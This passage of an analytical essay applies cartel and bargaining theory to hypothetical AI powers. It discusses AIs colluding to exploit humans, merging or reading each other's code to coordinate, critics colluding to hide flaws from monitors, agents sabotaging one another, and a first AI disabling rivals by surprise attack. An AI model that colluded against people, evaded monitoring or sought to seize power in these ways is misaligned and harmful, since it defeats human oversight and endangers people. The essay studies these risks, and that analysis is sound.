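The example so far assumes that humans can refuse an offer. Suppose instead that a power can take the whole 100 by force. If an attack costs 60, a power would rather attack than offer humans more than 60, so competition can't raise the human share much above that. Rivalry can still help humans, because a power that trades with them has a reason to defend them, which makes an attack more expensive. Colluding powers lose that reason. If nobody defends humans and taking everything costs only 4, the two powers can leave humans with nothing and keep 48 each, more than the 45 each would earn by paying for cooperation.

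Humans might also have to choose a partner permanently, for example by putting one system in charge of the power grid and the army. Collusion would then fail at any δ, because the losing power would have no later round of bidding in which to punish its rival for making a better offer. Both powers would promise humans nearly everything. But once chosen, the winner would have no rival and could cut the human share back to 10, so only payment in advance would be safe. With a δ of 0.9, a winner that pays humans 10 and keeps 90 each period holds a position worth 900 in total. Competing powers would pay up to 900 in advance for that position, and humans would do well if the winner could not take the payment back.

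### The case for joint exploitation

AI powers could collude against people even if they disliked each other. Two powers with different goals would each prefer half of the world's resources to a destructive war or to being switched off by humans. They would have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals were exact opposites, so that every gain for one was an equal loss for the other. Setting hostile systems against each other therefore protects people less than it might seem to.

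The powers might also talk to each other far more often than they talk to humans. Suppose people offer to help power A against power B in return for protection. A may hold thousands of talks with B before it meets the humans again. It can use the human offer to get a better one from B, and the two can settle on terms that leave humans out. People would learn of the deal too late to improve their own offer.

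Talking helped people collude in the Exeter experiment, but those sellers had an obvious price to agree on. AI powers would have to divide computers, energy and influence, and might disagree for a long time about what each deserved.

European colonial history offers an example of rivals cooperating against outsiders. European states fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves, largely by negotiation. In 1900 eight countries sent troops to China against the Boxer uprising, and two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other four years later. The laws and treaties that Europeans used among themselves usually did not protect local rulers.

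Rivalry among Europeans did sometimes help the people whose land they wanted. In eastern North America, Britain and France courted Native nations with trade and gifts for decades. After France's defeat there, the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back the gifts, and in 1763 many of these nations went to war against the British. Southern planters competed for freed workers until the state helped them stop. In both cases, weaker people benefited from the competition but could not keep it going.

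The comparison with AI is loose. European governments shared diplomatic customs and had long made treaties with each other. AI powers from different companies might have less in common, or they might have more if they were trained on the same texts.

AI powers might also have ways to cooperate that governments lack. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two corporations. Corporations that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what the other side hides. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers and employees serve the owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for corporations, because two AIs could create a third to pursue both sets of goals. In the bidding model, two powers that merged would become a monopolist that paid humans 10 however little it cared about the future, because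 no rival would be left to outbid it.

In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out a difficulty with keeping AI under human control. An AI that humans can shut down or alter could hardly merge with one that they can't. If merging brings a large advantage, AIs under human control would fall behind the rest.

Today's AI systems cannot merge in this way. Nobody can state a neural network's goals precisely enough to combine them with another's, and an AI power might lie about its goals. The ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, which would give people time to notice, but it could still improve past a safe level.

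Some people expect a balance of power to keep humans safe, because many companies and governments will have advanced AI. This works if each AI sides with its owner. If the AIs side with each other, the balance that matters is between all the AIs and all the people, and another company's AI strengthens the AIs' side.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tacit collusion normally requires rivals to expect future rounds, because they can punish a deviation only after it has happened. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players can cooperate even in a single round if each one is a program that can read the other's code. Game theorists call the result a program equilibrium.

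In the bidding model, each power could run a program that offers humans 10 if the other program's code is identical to its own, and 100 otherwise. If both powers run it, each offers 10 and keeps 45. If one power switches to a program that always offers 11, the other's program detects the difference and offers 100, so the switch earns nothing. Neither power can gain by changing its program, even if δ is zero and they will never meet again.

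Requiring an exact match is fragile, because one extra space in the code would start a bidding war. Researchers have since designed programs that cooperate if they can prove, or find by simulation, that the other program will cooperate too. A power would still need to know that the code it reads is the code its rival runs. Even then, reading it may not be enough, since nobody can yet look at the numbers inside a large neural network and reliably predict what it will do.

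There are also as many program equilibria as there are equilibria of repeated games. Two programs could hold the human share at 60 just as well as at 10. Humans have little influence on which of these happens, because the powers can't read a human mind the way they read code, so they can't make a deal that depends on what is in it. People could send an AI to negotiate for them, but they would first have to verify that it was loyal, and if they knew how to do that, they would have much less to fear from AI powers.

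### Using many systems without letting them collude

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argues that people can use very capable AI systems safely without trusting any of them. Some models would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in those plans. Humans would choose a plan, specialized agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the work.

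The argument rests on conditions much like those economists use for cartels. Collusion is easier for a few similar actors who can talk freely, meet repeatedly and see what the others do. Drexler therefore recommends many different systems with conflicting tasks and few channels between them. Developers would keep each model fixed while it answers a series of questions, so it could not remember earlier answers and reward or punish another system for them. They would also give it only the information its task requires.

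Collusion becomes especially hard if one honest critic can expose it. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of reporting a dangerous flaw rather than hiding it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89% if they decide independently, but only 20% if all ten are copies that make the same choice, so Drexler wants the critics to differ.

Opponents reply that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if all of them gained from it, perhaps one their designers never imagined. They also doubt that systems weak enough to be kept from colluding would be strong enough to protect anyone from the more powerful ones that come later. Drexler thinks the claim that advanced systems will inevitably collude is ill-founded. Competing systems could also help protect people by simulating attacks and searching for defenses, which people could then build before an attacker was ready.

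Drexler needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion to refute the claim that it is inevitable. The experiments in earlier sections give some support to the listed conditions, since language-model sellers charged less when there were more of them or when they knew less about each other. But developers may not accept the restrictions, because companies have commercial reasons to give their agents memory and open channels. The teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied did badly partly because messages failed to reach the right agent.

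The proposal also concerns systems whose memory and communication people still control, whereas AI powers would have escaped that control or would never have been under it. Drexler therefore offers a way to do without AI powers, but no reason to expect that they would compete for human favor.

### Are several powers safer than one?

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI ends up in charge, there is a 10% chance that it will be friendly to people, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will advocate for humanity. People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

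If each AI power independently has a 10% chance of being friendly to humans, the chance that at least one is friendly is 19% with two powers and 88% with twenty. But their values may not be independent, because companies train their models on similar data by similar methods. In the extreme case, either all twenty would be friendly or none would, and the chance of having a friendly power would be 10%, the same as with only one power.

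A friendly power would act like the maverick in a cartel case. It would offer humans nearly all of the 100 because it wanted them to have it, and the other powers would have to match the offer or do without human cooperation. This works best if the friendly power is large enough to work with everyone. A small one could help only some people, and the other powers could keep offering 10 to everyone else or attack it together.

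Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that several AI powers could fight long wars with each other, a danger that a single ruler does not bring. Humans may die as civilian casualties in such wars, even if many of the AIs wish them well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powers to one, but only if such wars are rare.

Others share this preference. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilization as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, and proposes it as an alternative to building a single all-powerful AI with the right values. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports research concluding that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. The researchers suggest a diverse collection of AI systems that balance and correct one another, and show that agents can influence each other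 without central control. But such influence can also harm outsiders. BP changed its rivals' behavior without central control, and Perth's drivers paid more for fuel as a result.

### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could give AIs a reason not to attack people. Companies own AI systems and can shut down or reprogram any that have the wrong goals. A capable AI with such goals therefore has little to lose by attacking first, and humans who understand this have a reason to attack first too. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation with these payoffs:

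| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. A treaty not to attack would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

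This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But discounting also limits the total value of an endless series of trades. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a series of daily trades worth 3 each is worth about 11,500, while a weekly series is worth about 1,600, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Peace then requires trades frequent or valuable enough to be worth more than an attack.

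Even with enough trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If an AI thinks humans are equally likely to attack or to trade, trade must be worth at least 6,000 for trading to be the better choice. This condition, called risk dominance, predicted cooperation in the laboratory better than the basic threshold did. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger, and think that granting rights would also signal that humans intend to keep the peace.

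Their argument requires that humans still have something to sell. Humans own the computers that AIs need, but an AI can buy these only once, so human labor has to stay valuable. Salib and Goldstein think it could, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour by designing drugs. Each hour it spends maintaining its own servers costs it $1,000, so it gains by hiring a person for that work at $50 an hour, even if the person takes ten times as long. But the argument fails if the person needs energy or land that the AI values more than the work. It also fails if the AI is so powerful that its time is never scarce, or that it could win a war with almost no losses.

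Peaceful trade can still be exploitation. The payoff of 3 for each side is an assumption, and the model that uses it has only one AI player, so no other AI bids against it. In the bidding model, humans cooperate peacefully whether they receive 10 or 100. AI rights might therefore prevent a war but still leave people with little more than their minimum if the AIs collude over what they pay.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might lose the incentives that make private law rights protect humans. But if an AI owns property, courts could fine it for breaking rules, which could in principle include a ban on collusion.

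The economist Robin Hanson, whom Dai quotes, also argues for relying on law. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbors who are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights." If the robots use the same law among themselves as with humans, they can't easily weaken human property rights without weakening their own. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep peace among themselves, so they would lose nothing by ignoring it when dealing with people.

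A shared law can also leave room for collusion, as antitrust law does, or protect the stronger side, as the anti-enticement laws did.

### Testing the arguments against the theory

The theory of tacit collusion describes the conditions that help rivals hold back from competing. Unlike gas stations, AI powers could enter open conflict instead of competing or colluding.

| Condition | Where it mainly points |
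|---|---|
| Few powers | Collusion |
| Fast reactions | Collusion |
| Visible offers and readable code | Collusion |
| Hidden strength | Conflict |
| Shared models | Collusion, but only weakly |
| Unequal growth | Conflict, or a single winner |
| A winner-take-all prize | Competition if humans decide who wins, otherwise conflict |

Few organizations can afford to build the most capable AI, so there may be only a few AI powers, which would make collusion easier. But AI powers are hard to count, because a million copies of one model may act as a single power if they share a goal, or as many rivals if they serve different owners.

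Fast reactions make collusion easier still. If the powers can change their offers every minute, it hardly matters how patient they are. People are slower to change partners. If a family needs a month to switch and the rival power matches a better offer within a minute, the power that made the offer gains almost nobody. Fast reactions help less against a move that can't be reversed, such as a surprise attack.

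Secret offers would help humans by making collusion harder to sustain. If a power notices only one in ten of its rival's better offers, the minimum discount factor (δ) that collusion requires rises from 0.5 to 0.91. A government or a large company could therefore get good terms in private, but ordinary people might still receive only the minimum, as Stigler expected of small buyers.

However, secrecy about military strength is dangerous. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that because war destroys resources, both sides could do better with a bargain. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would gain from any division that gives each more than that. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. Goldstein expects such disagreements between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities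 are hard to measure and the two may draw different conclusions from the same information.

AI powers that could read each other's code would have fewer disagreements of this kind among themselves. They could then easily make peace with each other, while they and humans might still misjudge one another.

AI powers that run on the same model would find it easier to arrive at the same low offer to humans without discussing it. But a shared model doesn't guarantee peace, since Anthropic's agents sabotaged others running on the same model. Similarity may do more to limit a conflict than to prevent one. Goldstein points out that enemies show restraint over things they both have, such as cities, borders and civilians. Two AI powers could agree to spare each other's data centers, but they would have no similar reason to spare a human city.

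Differences in size make collusion harder among firms, which helps their customers. Among AI powers, fast and unequal growth could lead to war before it led to better offers for people. Suppose that a war would again destroy 20% of everything, and that the leading power has an 80% chance of winning now but will have only an even chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 64% of the original total, which is 80% of the 80% that survives. Next year its rival could expect 40% from a war and would accept no less in a deal, so the leader could keep at most 60%. The leader therefore attacks now, unless the rival can bind itself to accept a smaller share later. Goldstein expects the same problem between AIs and humans, since AI abilities may grow in sudden jumps.

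Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model the start of such a race. The first AI to become powerful wants to disable all others before they can defend themselves, and it succeeds if

attack time < lag + defense time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If preparing an attack takes about 6 days, preparing a defense 3 and the lag is 60, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. If an attack takes 30 days, a defense 3 and the lag is 15, the chance that it ends up alone is about 0.3%. How quickly AIs become powerful makes no difference in this model if it takes both the same time.

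Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defenses, and that the lag may exceed the attack time. Either would be enough for the first AI to win, so people would never face a group of powers that could compete or collude.

Tacit collusion fails if whoever first builds some decisive technology will control everything afterward, because the powers then have no future gains from collusion to lose. If a power needs human help to build chips and power plants to win this race, it will compete for that help, and people should insist on being compensated in advance. If it can win by a surprise attack, it has no reason to seek human favor. The powers could avoid the race by agreeing to divide the prize, but each would have to trust the others not to keep working on the technology in secret. If they could read each other's code or merge, that agreement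 might hold, and they would no longer need to compete for human help.
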